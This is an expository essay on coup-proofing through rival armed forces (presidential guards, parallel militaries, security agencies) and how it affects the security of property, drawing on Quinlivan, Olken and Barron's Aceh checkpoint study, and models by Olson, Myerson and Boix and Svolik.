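# Coup-proofing by rival armed forces and its effect on the security of property

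## How rulers divide armed force to prevent coups

Coup-proofing is everything a ruler does to discourage coups or make them fail. In counterbalancing, one form of coup-proofing, the ruler divides the state's armed strength among several organisations with separate chains of command, so that a commander who wants to depose him must also contend with the others. The forces outside the regular army's command are its counterweights. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book on counterbalancing, names presidential guards and militarized police as examples, and some rulers have added party militias. These forces also affect property owners, because they are armed and need funding. They may rob owners, protect them, or discourage the ruler from robbing them himself.

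### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs soldiers to fight foreign enemies and domestic rebels, but soldiers strong enough to do that are also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) report in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A few countries, such as Costa Rica and Samoa, avoid this dilemma by having no military. Other rulers keep the army too weak for a coup and accept that it may also be too weak for a war.

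McMahon and Slantchev think the usual statement of the dilemma leaves something out, and they show it with a small model. A ruler appoints a general of competence θ and gives him resources m. Against an opponent with resources M, the general wins with probability θm / (θm + M). The ruler's own defences count as 1, and the threat from outside the government, foreign or domestic, has size T. A loyal general keeps a benefit b, which is less than 1, provided that he beats the threat. A usurper gets the full benefit of 1, but he has to beat the ruler first and the threat afterwards, and the attempt costs him c. Writing p(1) for his chance against the ruler and p(T) for his chance against the threat, he gains from a coup only if

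p(T) × [p(1) − b] > c.

A larger threat lowers p(T), which lowers the value of the coup. The values θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2 illustrate this. With a threat of 0.5, the left side is about 0.29 and the general rebels. With a threat of 4, it is about 0.12 and he stays loyal, because he would probably soon lose any power he seized.

On this account, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always find a mix of rewards and restraints that keeps the general loyal, though sometimes this makes the army less effective. The ruler is in danger when the general knows more about the threat than he does, which is common because judging threats is part of a general's job. If the ruler prepares for a small threat, his army will be loyal, but a large threat will defeat it. If he prepares for a large threat and only a small one appears, the force he funded will depose him.

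Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by declining to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion. He adds that competent armies have less reason to save the ruler because they often survive the change of regime intact. Unlike most rulers, leaders who came to power through rebellion had to share control with their commanders during the fighting. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this history leaves such leaders better placed, because it makes later promises between them and their commanders believable.

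### How a coup unfolds

Powell and Thyne, who maintain a list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Pressure on a government does not by itself count as a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011) leave out a 1959 episode in which the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, because Frondizi himself stayed in office.

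*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) starts from Edward Luttwak's description of a coup in his handbook *Coup d'État*. A small group gains control of a critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest, which must then quickly accept the new authorities. Most soldiers have no part in the plot and learn of it only once it is under way. They can then join, resist or stay in barracks.

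Orbach (2017), reviewing the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, sets out three explanations of how officers choose sides in a coup. Luttwak treated a coup as a battle, which the faster and more skilful side wins. Others treat it as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. Singh rejects both views, drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects everyone else to choose. Officers want to avoid a civil war or ending up on the losing side, so they back whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore rush to the broadcasting station, where Singh thinks they should claim that the army has already joined them. Even if the claim is false, it may soon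 become true as officers who believe it join the coup. Senior generals succeed more often than captains partly because their colleagues are more likely to believe the claim from them.

Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh dismisses conviction too easily. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders were leaning towards them until the emperor, whom the plotters themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a major television station and made their broadcast, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's telephone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book in The Strategy Bridge, finds a similar difficulty in one of his own Ghanaian cases from 1967, where the plotters controlled the messages and loyal mid-level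 officers arrested them anyway. These cases don't refute the coordination account, since beliefs about the emperor worked largely by changing what every officer expected the others to do. But some soldiers evidently resist out of conviction, before they know who is winning.

A counterweight can therefore fight the plotters, and it can also discredit a false claim that the whole army has changed sides. Nobody will believe that claim while a guard division with its own tanks still surrounds the palace.

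### Counterbalancing and what resembles it

Counterbalancing requires a second armed body, under a different command, that could fight the army. Rulers usually combine it with measures that are possible with a single army, which makes it easy to credit one measure with the effects of another. A ruler can put relatives and members of his own ethnic or religious group in command. He can purge the officers he suspects, rotate the others so that none builds a following, plant informers among them, or pay them enough to prefer the status quo. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, adds that such rulers discourage joint exercises, in which officers of different units would learn to work together.

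A state may also keep parallel forces for reasons other than preventing coups. India has many such forces and a low risk of coups. It needs heavy mechanised units because of Pakistan and light, mobile ones against insurgents, and it trains and equips each for its own job. Dworschak calls this differentiation, a division of labour that looks like counterbalancing on an organisation chart. He also contrasts two presidents of Tunisia. Bourguiba funded the army well, let its three brigades train together and gave the Interior Ministry a separate force for riots. The army resented being sent against the uprisings of 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor, and units without the training or equipment for mass protests went over to the protesters in 2011.

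It is hard to tell from a count of forces whether a government created them as specialists or as rivals. Dworschak's index adds twice the square root of the number of forces to the sum of their squared shares of personnel. A single army scores 3, two equal forces about 3.33, and two forces split nine to one about 3.65. The lopsided pair scores higher because he treats a small unit beside a large army as a specialist, not a rival. He applies the index to uprisings in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, separating the countries by their underlying risk of a coup. Where that risk is low, the predicted chance that some of the security forces defect to the opposition falls from 76 to 14 per cent as the index rises from 3 to 5. Where it is high, a higher score probably makes defection more likely.

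The distinction is sound, but the measure is rough. The index still correlates at 0.54 with the conventional measure of counterbalancing. India alone has the highest scores, and the effect weakens somewhat when it is excluded. A small, well-armed palace guard would also count as a specialist, even though it may exist only to guard against the army.

### Quinlivan's five measures

Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded, including three in Syria in 1949 alone. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. He studied how they and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power, and found the same five measures in all three countries.

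The rulers began with people they had special reason to trust, a group Quinlivan calls a community of trust. The size of this group limits how a ruler can use it. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Ordinary policing in the United States takes a little over 2 per 1,000, and forcibly controlling a population in conflict, as in Northern Ireland, takes as many as 20. Saddam's own tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. A division needs about 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers, and on Quinlivan's figures a community of more than 70,000 could barely fill one even if it sent every man aged 20 to 39. A trusted minority can therefore guard a ruler but cannot supply a large field army, so to raise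 one he has to arm people he does not trust.

Rulers therefore take a second measure, creating a parallel military. This force must be stationed near the capital, with enough heavy weapons to stop whichever army units could get there in time, and must report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. It does not have to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia's National Guard recruits from tribes that supported the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the government sent the regular army to new military cities near the borders and placed large guard units around Riyadh, between the army and the capital.

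A force that protects a ruler can also threaten him, as happened in Syria. Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, four brigades that formed the largest force in Damascus. After Asad fell ill in late 1983, he suspected that Rifaat meant to replace him. He could oppose his brother's brigades only because he had built more than one counterweight. He brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and for weeks in early 1984 the brothers' troops confronted each other in the city. Rifaat gave way after a face-to-face meeting and later went into exile.

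The third measure is to maintain overlapping security agencies that watch the army, the population and one another, and that each report directly to the ruler. Quinlivan compares them to several sellers competing for one demanding buyer. He notes that this competition keeps the secret police active, which matters because a regime can fall if they do nothing, whereas an inactive army is no threat. Asad is said to have accepted telephone calls from only a handful of people, perhaps three or four security chiefs.

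The fourth measure was serious training for regular officers, which all three governments provided in academies and staff colleges. Quinlivan argues that a well-trained officer can work out that defeating the guards would take many units, so he has to bring more people into the plot, which increases the chance of discovery. This conflicts with the common claim, which Dworschak repeats, that rulers who fear coups deliberately keep their soldiers incapable. McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that claim, because an incompetent general wastes resources the ruler has to pay for. Separating the skill of individual officers from the ability of whole formations to work together resolves part of the conflict, since Quinlivan finds that coup-proofing does its damage at the higher levels.

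Money is the fifth means of preventing coups. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had oil revenue. Syria had less, and rewarded its key supporters partly with import licences and smuggling profits.

### The layout of Iraq's forces

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the clearest of Quinlivan's cases. Its armed forces can be seen as a set of rings from the border to the palace.

The regular army formed the outermost ring. In 1998 it had eighteen divisions, twelve of them infantry, mostly along the borders and the traditional invasion routes. It was the largest force, and the rest of the system existed to check it. The Military Security Service, an independent agency of about 5,000 people, operated inside the army and could place agents in every formation and at every level of command. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, officials of the ruling Baath Party also ran a militia called the Popular Army. It grew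 to perhaps 650,000 members, but they were lightly armed and poorly trained, and mostly guarded rear areas.

The Republican Guard was stationed closer in, with its own headquarters and, in 1998, six divisions. It operated separately from the army, and the chief of staff later said that it had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. The Guard had begun as a small force in the capital, and Saddam filled it with Baathists and, increasingly, men from Tikrit, his home town. In 1980 it was a single large brigade. During the war with Iran it grew to seven brigades by 1986, and then to twenty-eight after a meeting in March 1987 at which the leadership reportedly discussed the possibility of losing. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took competent officers from the army and drafted college students.

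As the Republican Guard grew, it became more useful in war but harder for Saddam to trust at home. At least one division seems to have stayed in or near Baghdad throughout the ground war of 1991. After the war, Saddam added another layer of protection, the Special Republican Guard, which had four brigades by 1998. It drew its men from the surviving Republican Guard divisions after a reshuffle to improve reliability, and one of its tasks was to protect the core of the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard. Bodyguards formed the innermost layer. Saddam had family ties throughout this system and married two of his daughters to key officials.

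The security agencies cut across these rings. Iraq's leaders learned the value of having several agencies in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, then the regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Nobody else had been in a position to watch him. The leaders then created more agencies and kept reshuffling them. The agencies' members had another reason to stay loyal, because they had taken part in the regime's crimes and could expect no mercy from its successors.

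### What it means for property to be secure

Property security is an owner's confidence that nobody will take what he owns. Three groups can threaten it. The ruler may confiscate a factory, or tax it until the owner gives up. The ruler's armed agents may act for themselves, as when a colonel demands a share of the business or soldiers at a checkpoint keep part of every load. Private rivals may steal the goods or seize the land while the police look away. One of these threats may grow as another shrinks. Owners face their own guardianship dilemma, because a guard force that clears the roads of bandits may then set up its own roadblocks.

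Some property rights depend on who holds them. A Syrian import licence under Asad was valuable because most people could not get one, and the government that granted it could give it to someone else. Quinlivan describes people in Saudi Arabia and Iraq sensing that whatever they had was a gift from the regime. Other rights belong to any owner, whatever his family, rank or politics, and courts enforce them equally. A country can have many secure fortunes that depend on the regime's favour but few rights that protect every owner, so an officer's confidence that he will keep his villa is poor evidence that a shopkeeper's property is secure.

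### The points in dispute

It is less clear that counterbalancing works than the long careers of Asad and Saddam suggest. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, and De Bruin objects that much of the earlier research has the same flaw, since studies of rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power cannot show that counterbalancing kept them there. She finds that coups against rulers with counterweights succeed less often, but that resentment in the army can provoke new attempts and a failed attempt is more likely to turn into civil war. The army may also retaliate while the ruler is still building the second force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) addresses this problem and treats the timing of counterbalancing as essential.

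Dividing armed force leaves regular soldiers worse equipped when new tanks go to the guards first, and the country may suffer more in war. The effect on property is disputed. If the guards live on licences, monopolies and extortion, other owners fund the ruler's safety. If several armed groups can each hurt the ruler, he may have to respect their members' property, but whether anyone outside those groups benefits is an open question.

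The account above applies to armed forces made up of people who can hesitate, talk to one another and change sides. An AI-operated force, in which AI runs the weapons, robots and command systems without needing soldiers' consent, would have no undecided officers for a plotter to win over. A ruling faction, the small group whose members jointly hold supreme power, might then dismiss its rival guards and stop paying for them. Each member might also come to fear whoever controls the machines, much as Asad came to fear his brother.

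## The case that rival forces make property less secure

A ruler who divides his armed force has to keep every part of it loyal, and people outside the forces bear much of the cost. Several armed bodies may also collect from the same merchant, with nobody to limit the total. And a ruler or officer who expects to lose his post soon has little reason to leave a business intact to tax later.

### What loyalty costs

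An army that attempts a coup succeeds with probability p and wins a prize V, or fails and suffers a punishment F. If it stays loyal it receives w, which stands for its pay and whatever else the ruler gives it. It does at least as well by staying loyal if

w ≥ pV − (1 − p)F.

A counterweight faces a different choice. When a coup begins, its officers can fight for the ruler or stay in barracks. Fighting costs them c, which covers the deaths they expect and the winners' revenge if they lose. Let π be the chance that their resistance saves a ruler who would otherwise fall, and R the value of the privileges they would lose with him. They fight only if

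πR ≥ c.

Invented figures illustrate how the two conditions combine. Suppose that F is 20, and that a coup's chance of success is 0.3 without a guard and 0.2 with one. The guard thinks its resistance has an even chance of saving the ruler (π = 0.5), and fighting would cost it 10, so it needs privileges worth 20 to be willing to fight.

| Prize V | Army's pay, no guard | Army's pay, with guard | Guard's privileges | Total with guard |
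|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 180 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 200 | 46 | 24 | 20 | 44 |

The guard makes a coup less likely to succeed and more likely to end in punishment, so the ruler can pay the army less to stay loyal. He saves 0.1 × (V + 20), which grows with the prize, while the guard's privileges cost a fixed 20. The guard therefore saves more than it costs when the prize is above 180. Below that, a ruler might still want one, since he rarely knows p or V exactly and the guard protects him if he has paid the army too little.

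Property owners can lose even when the guard saves the ruler money. At a prize of 200, the guard reduces the total bill from 46 to 44 by cutting the army's pay by 22 and adding 20 in privileges. The ruler can fund salaries from general taxes, but he often has to take privileges from particular people.

A ruler who does not trust his guard may add a second one, as both Asad and Saddam did. If each guard then expects the other to do the fighting, its own resistance is less likely to decide the outcome. When that probability, π, is 0.25, each guard needs privileges worth 40. The two together need 80, four times what a single guard needed.

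These conditions treat an army as one person, but officers in a real coup spend much of their effort guessing what other officers will do. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of formal models of dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2026) warn against mistaking a game between a dictator and a subordinate for a description of an actual regime. The figures illustrate only the direction in which the costs move and are not estimates.

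### Why a salary binds a guard less than a privilege

R counts only what the guard would lose if the ruler fell. An ordinary salary adds little to it, because a successor also needs soldiers and may well keep paying them. Suppose the guards think they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping their salary under a new ruler. Each unit of salary then adds only 0.2 to R. The ruler would have to pay 100 in salary to get the same resistance as from 20 in purely personal privileges.

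Licences, monopolies and seized land work better because they depend on the ruler's favour. A successor will want to give import licences to his own supporters. A monopoly lasts only while the government keeps competitors out. Seized land may tie its holder to the ruler most closely, since the former owner wants it back and will probably ask the next government for it. Shared crimes tied Iraq's security officers to Saddam in much the same way.

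Each of these privileges harms someone else. The licence shuts out a merchant who would have imported the same goods for less, the monopoly raises prices for every buyer, and the land is taken from its previous owner. The ruler also benefits from weak courts, because he wants his guards' property to be safe only while he is in power. If courts protected every owner equally under any government, a guard commander would lose nothing when the ruler fell. R would be zero, and the commander would have no reason to fight.

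A ruler who rewards his guards with privileges has a strong reason to protect property selectively. This is the most damaging part of the argument, because it makes insecurity part of how the system works and not merely a side effect of greed. It also fits the distinction in *The politics of land property rights* (Cai, Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili, 2019) between states that protect property for everyone and states that protect it only for powerful groups. The paper's example of selective protection is land in China.

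Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, reach a similar view of soldiers' pay from a different starting point. In their model, a rich elite needs an army to stop poorer citizens from winning democracy and redistributing income. The elite can give up repression and allow democracy. It can use the army for repression and pay soldiers an efficiency wage, which is pay high enough that a worker has something to lose by misbehaving. Or it can use the army for repression but pay soldiers less than that, setting w below pV − (1 − p)F in the notation above, and risk a takeover.

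Their model has a single military, which includes the secret police, so it has no counterweight and nothing that corresponds to R. But it does explain why soldiers value present pay over promises. A new democracy that inherits a strong army will want to shrink it at the first opportunity. Soldiers know this and discount whatever the government promises for later, and the government may be unable to pay them enough now to prevent a coup. A foreign enemy makes the promises more credible, because a government that needs its army will go on paying it. But under a dictator, a foreign threat means that soldiers' salaries give them even less reason to defend him, because they can expect a usurper to go on paying them too.

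Acemoglu and colleagues point to Guatemala and El Salvador, where elites created armies to repress the poor and the armies became strong enough to set up dictatorships in the 1950s. They also expect very unequal dictatorships to spend heavily on soldiers and little on public goods. Egorov and Sonin describe a trade-off in which a dictator who gives more to loyalists has less left for police and secret services. If ordinary policing suffers as a result, owners become more vulnerable to private thieves.

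### Tolls with nobody in charge

A government may let an armed unit collect money from the public, often through unspoken permission, and some rival forces have lived largely by extortion. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that corruption is especially high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. If several units run roadblocks on the same road, for example, each sets its toll without regard to the others, and travelers pay more in total than they would if one force controlled the whole road.

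Suppose the number of trips truckers make is 100 minus the total toll. A single toll-taker earns most by charging 50. Truckers then make 50 trips, and he collects 2,500. Now a second toll-taker, who answers to a different commander, sets up on the same road. If one charges q, the other earns most by charging (100 − q)/2. Both end up charging 33.3, so a trucker pays 66.7 in total.

| Toll-takers | Toll at each | Total toll | Trips | Total takings |
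|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |

Truckers pay more per trip and make fewer trips, and the toll-takers collect less in total. Two toll-takers would both earn more if they agreed to charge 25 each, but neither gains by lowering his toll alone. If one cut his toll from 33.3 to 32.3, his own takings would fall by about 1, while the other's would rise by about 33 from the extra trip.

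A ruler who divides his forces no longer has one commander who could set a single toll for all of them. He may also be unable to let the rival commanders agree on one, because they could use their meetings to plan a coup. He could set the tolls himself, but only if he can find out what soldiers at distant roadblocks actually charge.

The argument assumes that the trucker has to pass every roadblock. If two forces controlled separate roads to the same market, truckers would choose the cheaper road and competition would push the tolls down. Which case applies depends on whether an owner needs every force or can choose between them. An importer who needs a stamp from one force, safe passage from another and silence from the secret police has to pay all three, while a shopkeeper who can choose which of two forces protects him may pay less than if there were only one.

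### Truckers' payments in Aceh

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tested this reasoning on the roads of Aceh, an Indonesian province. In August 2005 a peace agreement ended a 30-year war between the government and separatist rebels in Aceh. The province then had 55,480 soldiers and police, divided among the army, a militarised police force and the regular police. The government withdrew 31,690 of them between September 2005 and January 2006, and many of their checkpoints disappeared.

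From November 2005 to July 2006, local surveyors rode with truckers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers usually travelled with an assistant, so the surveyors did not stand out. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, which was 13 per cent of the trip's cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned. At a checkpoint the driver typically offered between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. In 5,387 such payments, officers mentioned a specific violation only 21 times. A driver who did not pay risked a beating, a delay or a ticket that meant several days in court.

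The roads continued into the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody. On the route from Meulaboh to Medan, the average number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 to 2.5 a trip, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12. The officers in North Sumatra then raised their prices. For every 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints a driver could expect on the route, the average payment at a checkpoint in North Sumatra rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 per cent.

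The toll example leads to the same prediction. When three toll-takers become two, each raises his charge from 25 to 33.3, but the trucker's total falls from 75 to 66.7. Olken and Barron report that checkpoints across the two routes they studied fell by 80 per cent, from an average of 90 to 18. They estimate that this cut total payments at checkpoints by only 51 per cent, because the officers who stayed charged more.

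Higher prices alone do not prove that the officers acted independently, because a single commander in control of every checkpoint would also raise the price at those that remained, by enough to keep the total the same. Most of the estimates from North Sumatra are consistent with this. Olken and Barron therefore compared districts within Aceh, which lost their troops at different times. If one commander had set all the prices in a district, the total cost of crossing it would have stayed constant as checkpoints closed. Instead, a 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints reduced total payments in the district by about 0.6 or 0.7 per cent. A test using only the changes caused by the troop withdrawals also counted against central pricing, though its results were much less precise.

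Officers in a stronger position also charged more. Payments were about 17 per cent higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5 per cent higher for each additional officer at the checkpoint. On the Meulaboh route, payments rose by 16 per cent from the start of a trip to its end. Olken and Barron attribute this rise to bargaining, since a driver near his destination has fewer payments still to come, which leaves more for the officer to take.

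The government had sent these forces to fight a rebellion, not to balance one another, and even individual checkpoints did not coordinate. An undivided army can evidently have the same problem if its commanders do not control their men. Dividing the command makes matters worse only where a single command would have kept prices down, as one sometimes does. In a pilot survey on the road from Jakarta to Bandung, Olken and Barron found that truckers made most of their payments monthly to police officials and affiliated criminal organisations, and paid relatively little at checkpoints.

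### Rulers and officers who expect to leave soon

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why a ruler might limit what he takes. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to stay, takes a regular share in taxes and has a reason to keep order, since he collects more when people produce more. But an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield while he remains in office.

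Suppose a factory would be worth 100 to a ruler who seized it and pays him 15 a year in tax. The tax takes a little under seven years to bring in 100, so he will seize the factory if he expects to lose power sooner than that and leave it alone if he expects to last longer. Coups have removed many dictators, so they have good reason to consider how long they will last.

On this reasoning, a counterweight that prevents coups makes property safer. If a guard raises the ruler's expected tenure from five years to ten, the factory's owner is better off with the guard. But De Bruin found that a counterweight can also provoke the army into attempting a coup. Owners are probably in the most danger while the ruler is building the second force, because he fears for his position and needs property to give his new guards.

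Even a ruler who expects a long reign may seize some assets to secure the loyalty of commanders. An estate that a commander would lose if the ruler fell can be worth more to the ruler than its market price, because a salary that secured the same loyalty would cost several times as much. In such cases, comparing the asset's price with the future taxes on it understates what the ruler gains by seizing it.

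Officers may have shorter horizons than the ruler, particularly if he rotates them to prevent coups. Suppose a colonel takes 15 a year in protection money from the same factory and expects a transfer in two years. He would collect only 30 before he left, so he gains more by stripping the factory, even if the ruler would rather keep it running. Rotation can therefore make property less secure even as it protects the ruler from his officers.

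### Terror, payoffs and new organisations

The political scientist Stephen Haber distinguishes three ways a dictator can control the people who might remove him. He can terrorise them, buy them off, or create more organisations so that no single one is strong enough to act against him.

Terror is the most dangerous of these strategies for owners, because a ruler who can imprison anyone he suspects can also take that person's business, and even rich supporters cannot count on keeping theirs. Buying rivals off makes the property that the ruler grants to people he needs fairly safe, but it leaves everyone else with higher prices and closed markets. Multiplying organisations increases the number of groups that the ruler has to pay and, where they are armed, the number that can take money from owners on their own account. But it also increases the number of people whose property he has some reason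 to respect.

*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) divides the subject differently from *Authoritarian Government*, Haber's 2006 chapter in a handbook of political economy. It lists just two main instruments, repressing rivals and co-opting them with positions of power. Multiplying organisations could count as both, since each new organisation gives the ruler more posts to hand out and another force to use against the rest.

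Boix and Svolik (2009) object to how much of this literature portrays dictators. They list Haber's work among recent models in which a single tyrant governs without constraint, and they point out that such regimes are a minority of dictatorships. Where commanders or party leaders share power, the ruler may be unable to choose terror or to create a new guard that would threaten them. The same objection applies to the factory example, which assumes that the ruler can seize the factory whenever he would gain from it.

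### Rich treasuries and single predators

The argument about privileges is weaker where the state has ample money. A government with oil revenue can pay its army well without confiscating anything. It may also be able to pay a guard so much that the guard would risk a real loss if the ruler fell, even though a successor would probably continue the salary. In the illustration above, this took 100 in salary instead of 20 in privileges, which some oil states could afford but most poor states could not.

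But wealth also raises the prize. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that natural resources have an ambiguous effect on a regime run by a civilian elite, because they give the elite more money to buy off the military but also give the military more to gain from a coup. In the loyalty example, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raised the total bill with a guard from 24 to 44. If the extra 100 is oil income that the ruler can spend, he can cover the increase without taking money from private owners. If it is private businesses that a usurper could seize, the ruler will probably have to take the money from their owners.

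A single predator is also not always gentler than several. The lone toll-taker in the example charges everyone 50, and truckers who value the trip at more than that keep the difference. If he knew what each trip was worth to the trucker, he could charge that amount. Truckers would then make all 100 trips but gain nothing from them, and he would collect 5,000, twice as much as before.

Officials in Aceh used a crude version of this. They charged less for old trucks and low-value cargo. At one weigh station, they accepted coupons that a criminal organisation sold to drivers before the trip. Drivers with a coupon paid the attendants a flat fee, however overloaded their trucks were. Olken and Barron think the drivers who bought coupons were those who regularly carried heavy loads.

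A unified security service also leaves the ruler's chosen victim with no one to protect him. A ruler who wants a particular merchant's fortune can take all of it if a single force controls the port, the roads and the police stations. Where rival forces control them, the merchant may find a commander who will hide his goods from the ruler in return for a share.

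## The case that armed rivals keep a ruler from seizing property

A merchant who pays a commander to hide his goods is safe only while the ruler would find it dangerous to attack that commander. Some political economists use this point to defend armed rivals in general. A ruler can promise to leave his supporters' estates and businesses alone, but no court above him can enforce the promise. Property owners will therefore believe him only if they, or others who would act for them, can remove him for breaking it.

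### When a ruler keeps his promise

Let G be what a ruler would gain by seizing a group's property, W the value to him of staying in office, and d the chance that the seizure leads to his removal. He also loses L in future taxes and investment, because the owners stop producing and others send their money abroad. He does at least as well by keeping his promise if

dW + L ≥ G.

Suppose W is 100, L is 10 and G is 30. The ruler leaves the property alone if d is at least 0.2. If the owners command troops and can confer with one another, d might be 0.5, and the ruler would expect to lose 60 by seizing property worth 30 to him. If the only troops nearby are guards who answer to him alone, d might be 0.1. He would expect to lose 20 and gain 30, so he would seize the property.

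Olson's argument about rulers who expect to stay in power works through L. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) add that such a ruler has a reputation to protect with investors, and they report some support for the prediction that stable autocracies protect property better than unstable ones. A rival force that prolongs a ruler's reign could therefore raise L even while making the ruler harder to punish.

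| Situation | d | W | L | Expected loss from seizure | Choice when G is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners command troops and can confer | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 60 | Keeps promise |
| Guards answer only to the ruler | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Seizes |
| The guards also lengthen his reign | 0.1 | 150 | 10 | 25 | Seizes |
| The longer reign makes him value investment more | 0.1 | 150 | 20 | 35 | Keeps promise |

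A guard that raises the value of office by half can still leave owners worse off, because the ruler is much less likely to lose office even though he would lose more with it. Owners regain their safety only if the ruler's longer horizon raises L enough, and L may hardly rise for a ruler who lives on oil. If his force could never desert him, d would be close to zero and only L would protect owners.

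### Why a leader might want captains who can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks how a leader recruits supporters. Captains risk their lives in battle for rewards that the leader can pay only after winning, when he no longer needs most of the captains. If they expect him to cheat them, they will not fight and he never takes power. Myerson concludes that an ambitious leader gains by making himself easier to depose.

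In his model, the ruler of an island collects its revenue until a challenger defeats him. Challengers arrive at random. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much superior numbers count. The smallest income that will persuade a captain to fight is

c(δ + λ)/p,

where c is his cost of fighting, δ the rate at which he discounts future income, and λ the expected number of challenges a year. Captains accept less when they expect to win, which is one reason a leader wants many of them.

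Myerson gives an example with revenue of 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and s = 1.5. Each side ends up with 30 captains, so p is 0.5 and the ruler must pay each captain 5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 2.5. That totals 75, and the ruler keeps the remaining 15.

The ruler must now decide whether to keep paying. If he does, he receives 15 a year and loses a battle about once every ten years, so his position is worth 15 / (0.05 + 0.1) = 100. If he stops, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360. He would therefore cheat even if he knew every captain would desert him at the next challenge. He keeps paying only if the captains can overthrow him immediately, which reduces the value of cheating to zero.

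How far captains can restrain a ruler depends on whether they talk to one another. Myerson calls a leader absolute if his captains cannot communicate, so that only the man he cheated withdraws support. In a weak court, the captains hear one another's complaints and all desert him when the next rival appears. In a strong court, their loss of confidence immediately brings a challenge. In Myerson's example, an absolute leader cannot credibly raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court cannot do so above about 16. A leader with a strong court can still recruit against a rival with 38 captains. Regular gatherings at court help because even one courtier's unexpected absence can alert the others.

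Rulers who fear coups try to prevent this kind of communication. Asad dealt separately with a few security chiefs, and other rulers discourage joint exercises. In Myerson's terms, they are making themselves absolute. He accepts that established tyrants such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible could create enough suspicion among their courtiers to stop them from uniting. But he regards these tyrants as exceptions, because nobody who foresaw such treatment would have helped them to power. He thinks the secure privileges of the Soviet party elite after Stalin's death are more typical.

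The model may give too little weight to seized estates and shared crimes, which bind guards to a ruler whether or not they trust him to be grateful. A ruler with enough guards bound in this way can do without a court. The model best explains how a leader who is still rising to power, with no estates to hand out and no prisons, gathers supporters who are free to leave.

*Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson 2008) considers a similar choice, with investors in place of captains. The government's temptation to expropriate limits investment. Political liberalization can ease that limit and bring in more revenue, but it also increases the ruler's political risk. A ruler who liberalizes would be deliberately raising d in the condition above to make his promise believable. He may reasonably refuse, because people with the power to remove him for seizing property could also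 use it when he has not seized any.

### How allies detect cheating

Supporters who could depose a ruler still have to know when he has broken his promises to them. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik examine a dictator who is too weak to rule alone and promises his allies a share of the benefits. A crisis leaves nothing to share, and because he knows more about the government's finances than his allies do, he can falsely claim one and keep everything.

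Suppose a crisis really does leave a ruler unable to pay his allies one year in five. If they rebel whenever he fails to pay, they will turn on an honest ruler in every crisis, but if they always accept his excuse, he will be tempted to use it every year. Boix and Svolik argue that politburos, governing councils and legislatures reduce this problem because their members meet regularly under known rules, learn more about what there is to share, and notice when the ruler breaks the rules. The allies can then rebel only when he really cheats, which also makes an honest ruler safer.

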